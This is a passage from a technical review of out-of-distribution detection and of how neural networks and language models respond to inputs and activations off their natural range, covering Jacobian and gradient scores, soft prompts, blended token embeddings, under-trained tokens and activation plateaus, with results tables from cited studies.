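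### Jacobian norms as scores

One can also add random noise to an input and measure how much the output changes. By the noise formula given earlier, for small noise this amounts to estimating $\|J\|_F^2$. (The barrier detector for adversarial examples measures changes along a path to a reference image instead.)

The best evidence for such a score comes from text. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, measured the Jacobian of each transformer layer's output with respect to the layer's input. Computing the whole matrix would be slow, so they drew random vectors $v$ and $w$ with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 and used

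$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w^\top J v)^2\big] = \|J\|_F^2.$$

They averaged over 50 such pairs per input. The networks were RoBERTa and ELECTRA, two pretrained language models, which they trained further on eight text classification tasks. The unfamiliar texts came from a large and varied general corpus. Averaged over the eight tasks, the AUROC values were:

| Network | Highest probability | Jacobian norm, last layer | Mahalanobis distance |
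|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 78.5% | 80.6% | 92.5% |
| ELECTRA | 80.3% | 87.0% | 90.0% |

The Mahalanobis score is the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features vary in each direction. It beat the Jacobian norm in 15 of the 16 combinations of network and task, but it requires the training data, whereas the Jacobian norm requires only the network.

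Softmax saturation did not produce the Jacobian result, because these Jacobians do not include the softmax. In most cases, training changed the internal representations of familiar texts more than those of unfamiliar ones. Jelenić and colleagues conclude that training smooths the network around the data and leaves it largely unchanged elsewhere, which resembles the explanation based on leftover initial weights. RoBERTa was an exception on the harder tasks, where training also made the layers steeper at unfamiliar texts. When Jelenić and colleagues reduced three of the harder tasks to two classes each, the Jacobian score generally got worse at flagging unfamiliar texts and the highest probability got better.

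The Jacobian norm also responds to different kinds of change than confidence does. When the unfamiliar texts were news posts on topics missing from training, RoBERTa's Jacobian norm had an AUROC of 61.6%, compared with 69.5% for its highest probability. When they were reviews from another source and the task stayed the same, the Jacobian norm had an AUROC of 62.7%, compared with 54.3% for the highest probability. For ELECTRA, the highest probability was worse than chance on these reviews, probably because they were longer and had clearer cues, which made the network more confident.

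### Large is not always unfamiliar

Even an ideal model of a manifold can be either more or less sensitive off the manifold than on it. *Geometric instability of out of distribution data across autoencoder architecture* (Agarwala, Dees and Lowman, 2022) gives the example of projecting points onto a sphere. If the sphere has radius 1 and a point lies at distance $r$ from the centre, a small sideways step of length $s$ moves the point's projection by $s/r$. The projection therefore preserves the length of the step on the sphere, doubles it at $r=0.5$ and halves it at $r=2$.

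Agarwala and colleagues then trained autoencoders on MNIST and gave them images of random pixels. Autoencoders with few latent dimensions often turned this noise into convincing digits. Their Jacobians at the noise images frequently had different eigenvalues from those at real digits, so the Jacobians contained information that the reconstructions did not show. But the eigenvalues varied a lot between autoencoders with different numbers of latent dimensions, which makes a fixed rule such as "large means unfamiliar" unreliable.

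A detector can avoid this problem by learning which values are normal. In *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020) train a network to estimate the gradient of the log density of images at several noise levels. They record the gradient's length at each level for familiar images and fit a second model to these sets of lengths. The method flags an image if its set of lengths is unusual, whether the lengths are too large or too small. It separates CIFAR-10 from house numbers, which is hard for models that score images by their estimated probability density. However, the gradients come from a model of the data rather than a classifier, so this success does not show that a classifier's sensitivity would work as well.

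### GradNorm uses the gradients of the weights

GradNorm sounds like another sensitivity score, but it measures how a loss changes with the network's weights rather than with the input. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, compare the predicted probabilities with a uniform distribution over the $C$ classes. They take the gradient of

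$$-\frac{1}{C}\sum_k \ln p_k$$

with respect to the weights of the last layer and add up the absolute values of its entries. Familiar inputs get higher scores.

For the last layer this sum has a simple form. Let $h$ be the list of features that enter the layer, so the logits are $Wh$ plus a constant. The derivative of the loss with respect to logit $k$ is $p_k - 1/C$, and the derivative with respect to the weight $W_{kj}$ is that number times $h_j$. The score is therefore

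$$\Big(\sum_j |h_j|\Big)\Big(\sum_k \big|p_k - \tfrac{1}{C}\big|\Big).$$

The first factor is the size of the features, and the second measures confidence. With ten classes, the second factor is 1.78 if one class has probability 0.99 and the others share the rest equally. It is 0.8 if the top class has probability 0.5, and 0 if all classes are equally likely.

If the target is the predicted class instead of the uniform distribution, the second factor becomes $2(1-p_{\max})$, which falls as confidence rises. Huang and colleagues found that the trend reverses and that the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap much more. This makes sense because familiar images tend to have larger features but smaller $1-p_{\max}$, so the two factors push the score in opposite directions.

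On ImageNet, GradNorm had an average false acceptance rate of 54.7% across four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 77.0% for the highest probability and 81.7% for the Mahalanobis distance. Using the gradients of all layers raised GradNorm's rate to 69.4%.

Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, asked whether the gradients contribute anything. They replaced GradNorm with scores that need only the features and the outputs:

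| Score | AUROC, six pairs of small datasets | AUROC, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 90.6% | 86.4% |
| Confidence factor of GradNorm alone | 93.5% | 81.6% |
| Size of the features × energy | 89.6% | 87.9% |

Energy is the logarithm of $\sum_k e^{f_k}$, where the $f_k$ are the logits, and it is close to the largest logit when that logit is much larger than the rest. On the small datasets, the confidence factor alone worked better than GradNorm. On ImageNet, the size of the features helped, but multiplying it by the energy worked better than GradNorm and required no gradient.

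Igoe and colleagues also tested an older explanation by Lee and AlRegib, who proposed that an unfamiliar image requires large changes to the network because the network lacks the right features for it. If so, gradients from the earlier layers, which extract those features, should be informative. Igoe and colleagues built a score by adding the loss on one training image per class to the loss on the new image. It reached an AUROC of 92.5% with the last layer's gradients but only 78.7% with the whole network's.

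These experiments are strong evidence that GradNorm does not depend on information unique to gradients. They do not show whether input gradients are useful, because every gradient score in them used gradients with respect to the weights.

### Results on a common benchmark

Early papers each chose their own datasets and tuning procedures, but the OpenOOD benchmark gives detectors the same networks and test images. It distinguishes near shifts, where unfamiliar images resemble the training data, from far shifts, where the difference is obvious. For a CIFAR-10 network, photographs from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are near, while digits, house numbers, textures and scenes are far.

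Chen and colleagues compared PRO with other methods on this benchmark in 2025. GEN, a baseline in their tests, is a confidence score that uses several class probabilities instead of only the highest. KNN is the distance to a nearby training example in feature space. ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features leave the subspace that training features mainly occupy. The table gives the average AUROC for ordinary ResNet18 networks:

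| Method | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| ODIN | 82.9% | 88.0% | 79.9% | 79.3% |
| PRO with highest probability | 89.1% | 90.5% | 80.8% | 78.3% |
| GEN | 88.2% | 91.4% | 81.3% | 79.7% |
| PRO with GEN | 90.7% | 92.3% | 81.4% | 79.8% |
| KNN | 90.6% | 93.0% | 80.2% | 82.4% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

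Despite its early success, ODIN is worse than the plain highest probability in three of the four columns. Chen and colleagues think ODIN raises confidence too much on unfamiliar images from near shifts, while confidence on familiar images has little room to rise. PRO improves GEN by 2.5 percentage points on near shifts for CIFAR-10, but only 0.1 points on CIFAR-100. KNN matches the best version of PRO on near shifts for CIFAR-10 and beats it on far shifts for both datasets.

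On ImageNet, PRO still improves detection somewhat on near shifts, but not significantly on far shifts. The best methods there cut off or rescale some of the network's activations before computing the score. Chen and colleagues found that the same small perturbation changes a network's confidence on familiar images more when the network has more classes. If confidence on familiar images is also sensitive, a detector has less contrast to use.

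Simple feature distances are not always better either. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 62.0% in Huang and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, although it worked very well on text.

### Confident mistakes

Low sensitivity does not show that an answer is correct. Novak and colleagues plotted the Jacobian norm of the probabilities against the loss for individual test images. The images with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude below those of correctly classified ones.

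The cause is again softmax saturation. If $p$ is the probability of the true class, the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.24 for a correct but low-confidence prediction with $p=0.6$, but only about $10^{-6}$ for a confident mistake with $p=10^{-6}$. If one wrong class has nearly all the probability, the slopes of the other probabilities are tiny too. These were ordinary test images, but the same problem affects any unfamiliar input that the network classifies with high confidence.

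### High confidence far from the data

We should expect a ReLU network to be extremely confident far from the data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$ makes the network's confidence in some class approach 100%.

The proof uses the linear regions. There are finitely many of them, and each is convex, so the ray $\alpha x$ cannot leave a region and return to it later. From some point on, it stays in a single region, where every logit has the form

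$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k^\top x + a_k.$$

The logit of the class with the largest $v_k^\top x$ increases relative to each of the others at a constant rate, so that class's softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem assumes that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in any region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

Suppose there are two classes and the logit that separates them is $2\alpha$:

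| $\alpha$ | Probability | Slope of logit | Slope of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 2 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.035 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 2 | 0.00009 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 2 | 0.000000004 |

A detector that flags inputs with steep probabilities would rank the last input as the most familiar. Switching to the logits doesn't help, because their slope is the same at $\alpha=10$ as at $\alpha=10$ million. A temperature of 1,000 doesn't help either, because the network still reaches the same confidence when $\alpha$ is 1,000 times as large.

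Images have a limited range of pixel values, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. Hein and colleagues therefore scaled up random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 on MNIST to 28 on house numbers. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range, the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of them.

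Training can reduce this confidence within the valid range. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give all classes equal probability on noise images and on the nearby images where confidence was highest. For a CIFAR-10 network, this lowered the average confidence on house numbers from 0.80 to 0.26 without increasing the error on CIFAR-10. The average confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs was 0.76 both before and after, so training on noise, which lies far from the manifold of photographs, does not always lower confidence on unfamiliar photographs.

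A different architecture can behave correctly at any distance. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms

$$e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2},$$

one for each training example $x_i$. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, so all classes get nearly equal probability. Such a network is also almost perfectly flat there. A detector that looks for high sensitivity would miss these inputs, although the network's own probabilities would reveal them.

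### The conflict between detection and robustness

Detecting that an input has left the manifold requires some internal feature to change, while robustness requires the network's answer to stay the same. In the earlier example with data on the plane $z=0$, the function $f=x$ is perfectly robust to changes in $z$, but an input with $z=100$ gets the same output as a real example with the same $x$, so no test based on that output can tell them apart.

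The two aims are compatible if the answer and the detector use different features. A network could compute both $x$ and $z$, give $x$ as its answer and use $|z|$ as a measure of unfamiliarity. But nothing in ordinary training makes the network keep $z$, because $z$ does not help classify the training data. Researchers call it feature collapse when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the same features as familiar ones. No later calculation can then recover the difference, whether it uses distances, probabilities or gradients of the last layer.

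Two designs from 2020 try to prevent feature collapse. DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, applies the idea of the radial basis function network to learned features. Each class $c$ has a centre $e_c$ and a matrix $W_c$, and the network's score for the class is

$$K_c(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|W_c h(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of features, $n$ is the number of entries in $e_c$ and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the score falls with distance. An input far from every centre gets a low score for every class. To keep the features responsive, training adds a penalty proportional to

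$$\Big(\big\|\nabla_x \textstyle\sum_c K_c(x)\big\|^2 - 1\Big)^2.$$

Robust training penalizes only large gradients, whereas the two-sided gradient penalty also penalizes gradients that are too small. But it controls only the gradient's total length, so a gradient of $(1,0,0)$ is not penalized even though it makes the output insensitive to $z$.

SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), by Liu and colleagues, limits how much distances can shrink in any direction. It uses residual blocks, which add a correction $g(h)$ to their input $h$. If $g$ changes by at most $c$ times as much as its input, with $c<1$, then

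$$(1-c)\,\|h-h'\| \le \|h+g(h)-h'-g(h')\| \le (1+c)\,\|h-h'\|.$$

SNGP enforces such a limit by rescaling the weight matrices. Its last layer is an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. The upper bound also helps robustness, because a small change in the input cannot move the features far.

The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With $c=0.5$ and ten blocks, distances may shrink to a thousandth of their original size or grow 58-fold. The guarantee also cannot hold for a whole network that reduces 3,072 pixel values to a few hundred features, since no continuous map into fewer dimensions can preserve all distances even approximately. Distance in pixel space is also a poor measure of familiarity, because a slightly shifted photograph of a cat can be further from the original than a photograph of something else is.

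Chen and colleagues' results offer a rough check on whether robust networks lose the features that detection needs. Between their ordinary and their robust CIFAR-10 network, the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 87.9% to 74.9% and that of ViM from 91.9% to 88.1%, as the conflict would predict. But KNN, which uses the same kind of information, improved from 92.2% to 93.3%. The robust network's features must therefore still separate many unfamiliar images from familiar ones, even if some distance measures no longer pick up the difference. (Whether sensitivity can distinguish natural from synthetic activations inside language models is a matter for a later section.)

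## How do language models respond to embeddings that match no token?

When a language model receives a blend of two words' embeddings, its answer usually fits one of the words, and the answer switches fairly abruptly as the blend shifts from one word to the other. Vectors found by gradient descent can change a model's behaviour in ways that no nearby word does, so models do not simply treat a vector as its nearest token.

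A token is a word or a piece of a word, and its embedding is the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input. Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, so when the input is text, the embedding at each position can be only one of 128,256 vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions. These vectors are isolated points with no tangent directions, so every small change to an embedding is a step in a normal direction, and almost every possible vector is off the manifold. Unlike pixel values, embeddings are learned, so training can move the points as well as change the network's response to them.

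### Blends of two words

Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, gave six models weighted averages of two words' embeddings. As the average moved from "apples" to "bananas", Llama 3's answer to whether they are red changed smoothly from yes to no, while its answer to whether they are a fruit stayed yes.

A further test used 50 pairs of words, with four yes-or-no questions each, and moved from one word to the other in 40 steps. Abruptness was defined as the steepest slope of the output divided by its total range. A straight ramp would score 1, and a jump within a single step would score about 40. The average score was 6.2, with models ranging from 5.0 to 9.3. An S-shaped curve with a score of 6.2 goes from 10% to 90% of its total change in about 18% of the distance between the words. This is too gradual for a literal nearest-token rule, but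 much more abrupt than a steady blend.

In 21% of the usable cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" rose at least 0.05 above both of its values for the two words, or fell at least 0.05 below both. Some models also gave green as the most common colour of an apple-banana blend. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between apples and bananas that is neither red nor yellow.

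A simpler explanation follows from a calculation by Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*. If the logits change linearly along the blend, the probabilities at the midpoint are proportional to the geometric means of those at the ends. With made-up probabilities for three colours, the result is:

| Colour | Apples | Bananas | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
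| Red | 0.799 | 0.001 | 0.11 |
| Green | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.78 |
| Yellow | 0.001 | 0.799 | 0.11 |

The model answers green because green is the second most likely answer for both fruits. A nearest-token rule could not produce this answer, but averaging the two fruits' logits can, even if the model has no concept of an intermediate fruit.

Backour also ran a more controlled test, with 1,000 questions such as whether something is hot or cold. The blend took the place of a word such as "lava" or "fridge". Let $s_w$ be the model's internal state when the first word has weight $w$, so that $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the states for the first and the second word alone. The weight that survives in that state is

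$$\alpha(w) = \frac{(s_1-s_0)^\top (s_w-s_0)}{(s_1-s_0)^\top (s_1-s_0)}.$$

If the model preserves the blend, $\alpha(w)=w$. Backour's score is 1 in that case and 0 if the state jumps from one word to the other at $w=0.5$. In the last layer, the scores were:

| Model | Trained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.13 | 0.61 |
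| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.16 | 0.57 |

The architecture alone distorts the blend somewhat, and training makes the response much more step-like, especially in large models. This is good evidence for the "flat near data, steep between" pattern, because the random weights provide a baseline and saturation of the output softmax cannot affect the internal states. In Qwen3.5-4B, the score was still 0.82 after the first layer and fell gradually over later layers, so the model does not look up the nearest token at the input.

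This evidence has two limits. The two words in each question always had different answers, so the state had to change somewhere between them, just as a classifier's output has to change between a 2 and an 8. The line to another word is also only one of thousands of directions in which an embedding can change, so at a token the model could still be highly sensitive to small changes in other directions.

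### Words with fractional length

Marro and colleagues also varied how long a word "lasts". In a transformer, attention computes a weighted average of vectors $v_k$ from the tokens so far. They multiplied each token's weight by a duration $d_k$:

$$y = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_k d_k\, e^{q\cdot k_k/\sqrt d}\; v_k.$$

The exponential measures how well token $k$ matches the current position's query, and $Z$ makes the weights add up to 1. Setting every duration to 1 gives the ordinary model. The experiments with shorter durations also moved the tokens' positions closer together.

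Llama 3 was asked how many fruits are mentioned in a sentence containing the word "apple" four times. As the duration of those four words shrank, its answer fell from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1. Across 200 counting tasks, the six models gave on average 2.9 times as many different answers as they would have if duration made no difference. When the duration of the "13" in a sum like 24 + 13 shrank, the models usually answered as if it had a single digit.

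These results provide little evidence about how models respond to points between token embeddings, because every embedding used belonged to a real token. Only the positions and attention weights were unfamiliar. The counting result also has a less surprising possible explanation. Four words of duration 0.25 are together as long as one ordinary word, so a model whose count depends partly on total length would answer 1 even if it had no representation of a quarter of a word.

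### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors added to a model's input. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors to improve performance on a task, while the model's weights stay fixed. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) reports that the words nearest to each learned vector formed tight groups with related meanings, but that the prompts as a whole made little sense.

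Soft prompts can have large effects. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used pairs of models, one of which had received additional reinforcement learning in mathematics, coding or multi-step computer tasks. They trained a soft prompt of 256 vectors to make the other model imitate the one with additional training. In 22 of 23 cases, the soft prompt recovered at least 90% of the improvement. For example, it raised Qwen3-32B's success rate on a test of fixing real software bugs from 24.9% to 45.7%, compared with 44.1% for the model it was trained to imitate. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose some versions of the prompts by their scores on the same tests.

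We can learn almost nothing about these vectors from their nearest tokens. In six models, 84–100% of the vectors were still closest to the token they started from, but in five of the six, the median cosine between a vector and that token was only 0.25–0.34. At a cosine of 0.3, 9% of a vector's squared length lies along the token's direction. The starting token can still be the nearest because most directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the other tokens are even further away.

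This rules out nearest-token behaviour as a general explanation, because if only the nearest token mattered, most of these vectors would have the same effect as before training. In one mathematics model, the soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the two models' predictions, while written instructions to check the work closed at most 2.1%. The soft prompt made the model check its intermediate results more often, which is easy to describe, but none of the tested instructions reproduced its effect.

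Replacing a soft prompt's vectors with their nearest tokens usually destroys the prompt's effect. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this produces gibberish and loses all of the improvement. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* describes a prompt trained to make answers concise, whose nearest words included "London" and a Chinese word for "intimidate", each with a cosine similarity of about 0.09. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) hypothesizes that for any text, there is a soft prompt whose nearest tokens spell it out but which solves an unrelated task almost as well as the best soft prompt does.

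But a prompt can be unreadable without being off the manifold. Patel and colleagues searched among real tokens for a prompt that helps a model classify film reviews. One result, "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", gave an accuracy of 81%. Rewarding more natural wording lowered the accuracy to 71% and still produced nonsense. In models that process both images and text, *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) found that replacing soft prompts with the nearest words or image patches kept most of their benefit. For language models, *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) found no earlier dedicated model that could reliably translate soft prompts into fluent text.

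*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports experiments in which vectors outside the vocabulary could steer even untrained networks, in ways that real tokens could not. This casts doubt on the idea that training gives meaning to the space between tokens. A successful soft prompt shows that useful vectors exist and that gradient descent can find them, but not how the model would respond to a typical vector in the same region.

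### Blended tokens as reasoning steps

Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering, choosing one token at a time. Some recent methods feed back a continuous vector instead, in the hope that the model can pursue several lines of reasoning at once. Coconut, from 2024, uses the model's last internal state as the next input and requires additional training. *Soft Thinking* (2025) requires none. It averages the embeddings of possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities $p_i$:

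$$\tilde e = \sum_i p_i e_i.$$

*SofT-GRPO* (2025) says that models can use these vectors without being trained to because the vectors stay inside the convex hull of the token embeddings, though some points in the hull are more readable than others. As with photographs, a blend can be inside the hull and still be unlike the training data. *Soft Thinking* describes its blends as out-of-distribution inputs and warns that long chains of them can become unstable.

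When a model receives a blend of token embeddings, the most probable token dominates its predictions. In *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared a model's predictions after a blend with its predictions after each of the blend's two most probable tokens. The blend gave nearly the same predictions as the first token and very different ones from the second. When they set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand, signs of both tokens appeared in the first two or three layers, but the first dominated in later layers.

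This makes plain Soft Thinking behave much like always choosing the most probable token. Wu and colleagues restored some variety by adding random noise to the blend's weights. These are average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and coding:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Plain blends | Blends with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.5% | 72.1% | 79.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.4% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
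| Skywork-OR1-32B | 83.0% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

Noisy blends beat ordinary sampling by about one percentage point at most, so most of the recovery probably comes from the randomness, which ordinary sampling also has, rather than from the extra information in a blend.

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) replaced single blends with their most probable token during Soft Thinking. The internal states hardly changed, with average cosine similarities above 0.99. This is weak evidence of snapping, because most blends were already close to a single token and even a perfectly smooth model would have responded in much the same way. In QwQ-32B, the average entropy of the blend weights was 0.18 nats, equivalent to a two-token split of about 96 to 4. The hand-set blends of Wu and colleagues and the controlled blends of Backour are better tests.

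Feeding blends back can also make one token win without any step in the network's response. Suppose two candidate tokens have weights $w$ and $1-w$, and let $u = 2w-1$. Backour shows that if the logits respond linearly and neither side has an overall advantage, then

$$u_{t+1} = \tanh\!\left(\frac{L\,u_t}{2}\right).$$

$L$ measures how strongly each candidate favours its own continuation over the other's. With $L=4$, a split of 55 to 45 becomes 93 to 7 after four steps. With $L=1$, it becomes 50.3 to 49.7, so the lead almost disappears. The lead grows when $L$ is above 2 and shrinks when it is below 2, and the measured values in two models were mostly above 2. A chain of reasoning that settles on one path is therefore not by itself evidence that the network snaps to tokens.

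Training a pretrained model with continuous steps does not necessarily make it use them. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models with Coconut on a logic puzzle. Removing the continuous steps afterwards lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, so the models had learned to answer without them. Small models trained from scratch did rely on the steps, and the accuracy of a two-layer model fell from 94.5% to 13.8% without them. Pretrained models can accept continuous inputs without additional training, but so far the clearest evidence that a model uses them to hold several possibilities at once comes from models trained with them from the start.

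### Tokens that training hardly touched

Some tokens are in the vocabulary but hardly ever in the training data. This can be because the vocabulary usually comes from a separate program, the tokenizer, which may have been built from different text. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain in *Fishing for Magikarp* that if a token never occurs in training, its input embedding keeps its initial value, or shrinks towards zero under weight decay. The same is true of the weights of a pixel that is always black.

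When a model uses the same embedding table for input and output, even the embeddings of unused tokens move during training, because training lowers the probability of every wrong token at each prediction. These embeddings all move in a similar direction, which Land and Bartolo use to find them. In models with separate tables, they look for unusually short input embeddings instead. They then test the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that would make a model repeat any normal token, and count a token as under-trained if the model's probability of repeating it stays below 1%.

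The number of such tokens depends on how well the tokenizer's data match the model's:

| Model | Tokenizer | Under-trained tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2 | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-NeoX | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX | 178 |

GPT-NeoX was trained on the same data as its tokenizer, whereas OLMo uses that tokenizer but was trained on different data. The token "SolidGoldMagikarp" failed the test in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. In OLMo, whose training data are public, the embedding-based measures also closely tracked how often each token occurred in those data. These comparisons are strong evidence that tokens fail the test because they are missing from the model's training data.

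Under-trained tokens can lead to garbled or invented output, but a model's failure to repeat such a token does not show that the input embedding is responsible. The model can fail because training has lowered the token's output probability, even if the input embedding works well. A cleaner test would put the token in a question whose answer uses only common words. An odd answer at one unfamiliar vector also reveals little about sensitivity, because it does not show how fast the answer changes as the vector changes.

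Later work has focused on finding and preventing these tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes GlitchMiner, which uses gradients to search for tokens that make the model's next prediction as uncertain as possible. *MUTANT* (2025) changed the last 10% of a tokenizer's vocabulary to include multi-word sequences, and a model trained with this tokenizer had far fewer under-trained tokens. For models that are already trained, *GlitchPatch* (2026) proposes splitting the affected text into different tokens, which leaves the weights unchanged.

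## What happens when a language model's internal activations are pushed off their natural range?

Later layers of a language model absorb most small changes to its internal activations, but a larger change can switch the output abruptly. Natural activations can be changed more than random ones before this happens. This helps explain why models stay coherent when researchers alter their activations. It also complicates experiments that use such changes to find out how a model works, because an altered activation can produce the expected answer through a route the model never uses on real text.

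### Rotating an activation

In the basic experiment, the experimenter replaces an early layer's residual-stream vector $a$ at one token position, usually the last, with an altered copy. The remaining layers then run as normal, and the experimenter measures how much a late layer's activations or the next-token probabilities change.

Many of these experiments keep the vector's length fixed and change only its direction. To rotate $a$ by an angle $\alpha$ towards some direction, take the part of that direction at right angles to $a$, scale it to length 1 and call it $u$. The altered activation is

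$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\,a + \sin(\alpha)\,\|a\|\,u.$$

Rotating a vector by 40 degrees keeps its length fixed and moves it by 0.68 times that length. Fixing the length matters because most models rescale a vector before each layer processes it, so a step of a given size turns a short vector further than a long one. On a straight line between two perpendicular vectors of equal length, the midpoint is 71% as long as the ends, so part of any jump along that line could come from the rescaling.

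### Activation plateaus

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) were the first to report activation plateaus, in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*. They ran ten-token pieces of web text through GPT-2 small and rotated the activations after the first layer in random directions. The next-token probabilities barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees. They found no such plateau when they started from random vectors instead of natural activations.

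This experiment is relevant to both meanings of off-manifold sensitivity. Random directions are mostly perpendicular to whatever surface the natural activations occupy, so the plateau shows that the model is not very sensitive to moving natural activations off that surface. The model was more sensitive at the random vectors, which are off-manifold points.

Their use of KL divergence to measure change makes the plateaus look flatter than they are. KL divergence compares two probability distributions and is zero when they are equal. For small perturbations it grows with the square of the perturbation's size, so the curve starts out flat for any smooth model. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) got a step-shaped curve even when they altered the activation just before the model turns it into logits, where no layers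 remain to absorb the change. They therefore measured the distance between last-layer activations instead, and the plateau became a gentle slope. Natural activations still withstood larger perturbations than random activations did.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) shifted activations in a straight line from one natural activation to another. In models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families, the output typically stayed close to its starting value, jumped near the middle of the line, and then stayed close to its final value. The jump was sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while the outputs of models with random weights changed at a nearly constant rate. Training has the same effect on how models respond to blended input embeddings. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families,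 but not in Gemma.

These plateaus are much larger than linear regions. Qwen2 does not use ReLUs, but its layers contain gates whose sign plays a similar role. Between two dissimilar prompts, the output made one jump while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign.

In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to its MLP blocks, the parts of each transformer layer that process each position separately. Holding the MLP outputs fixed along the path removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference. The usual rescaling step is not essential, since a version of the model without it still had plateaus.

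The plateaus also grew flatter with each additional layer between the change and the measurement. Small effects compound quickly in a deep network. If each of 35 layers shrank a deviation by a tenth, for example, only 2.5% of it would remain.

Shinkle and Heimersheim found that the Frobenius norm of the MLPs' Jacobians peaks at the jump, and they connect this to the dips that Novak and colleagues measured around training digits. They suggest that the jump may be where the path leaves the data manifold. The language model evidence improves on the digit evidence by including a baseline with random weights and using a distance measure that avoids softmax saturation. But it has the same ambiguity, because the jump may only reflect the prompts' different continuations.

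One result favours the explanation based on different outputs. When Janiak and colleagues compared prompts ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output of a small Qwen2 model changed at a nearly constant rate, with no jump. Another possible reason for the missing jump is that the two prompts' activations are closer together than those of unrelated prompts.

### Basins and barriers

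The most detailed map of activation space comes from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They continued the rotation all the way round. Starting from an activation $x$, they traced the circle

$$\gamma(\theta) = \cos(\theta)\,x + \sin(\theta)\,\|x\|\,u$$

and passed every point on it through a block of one or more layers. They recorded two things at each angle: how much the block lengthened the vector, and how fast the block's output moved as the angle changed. A low speed means that the block packs neighbouring inputs closer together than it does elsewhere on the circle.

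Researchers compared natural activations from Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with three kinds of artificial ones. The first kind had random directions but realistic lengths. The second mixed coordinates from different natural activations. The third is the hardest to tell apart from natural activations because it came from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance.

Natural activations sat in a wide basin where the layers lengthened vectors only modestly, and in many layers they were on a small peak inside it. Gaussian activations fell into the same basin but missed the peak, and many layers even shortened them. Lengthening alone therefore separates the two kinds well in some layers, though not in all. The first three columns of AUROC values below summarise the 13 or 15 layers for which Finlayson and colleagues give results:

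| Model | Lengthening, best layer | Median layer | Worst layer | Barrier height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.3% | 89.7% | 55.5% | 96.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 99.7% | 92.8% | 61.8% | 98.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 96.5% | 83.0% | 47.8% | 93.8% |

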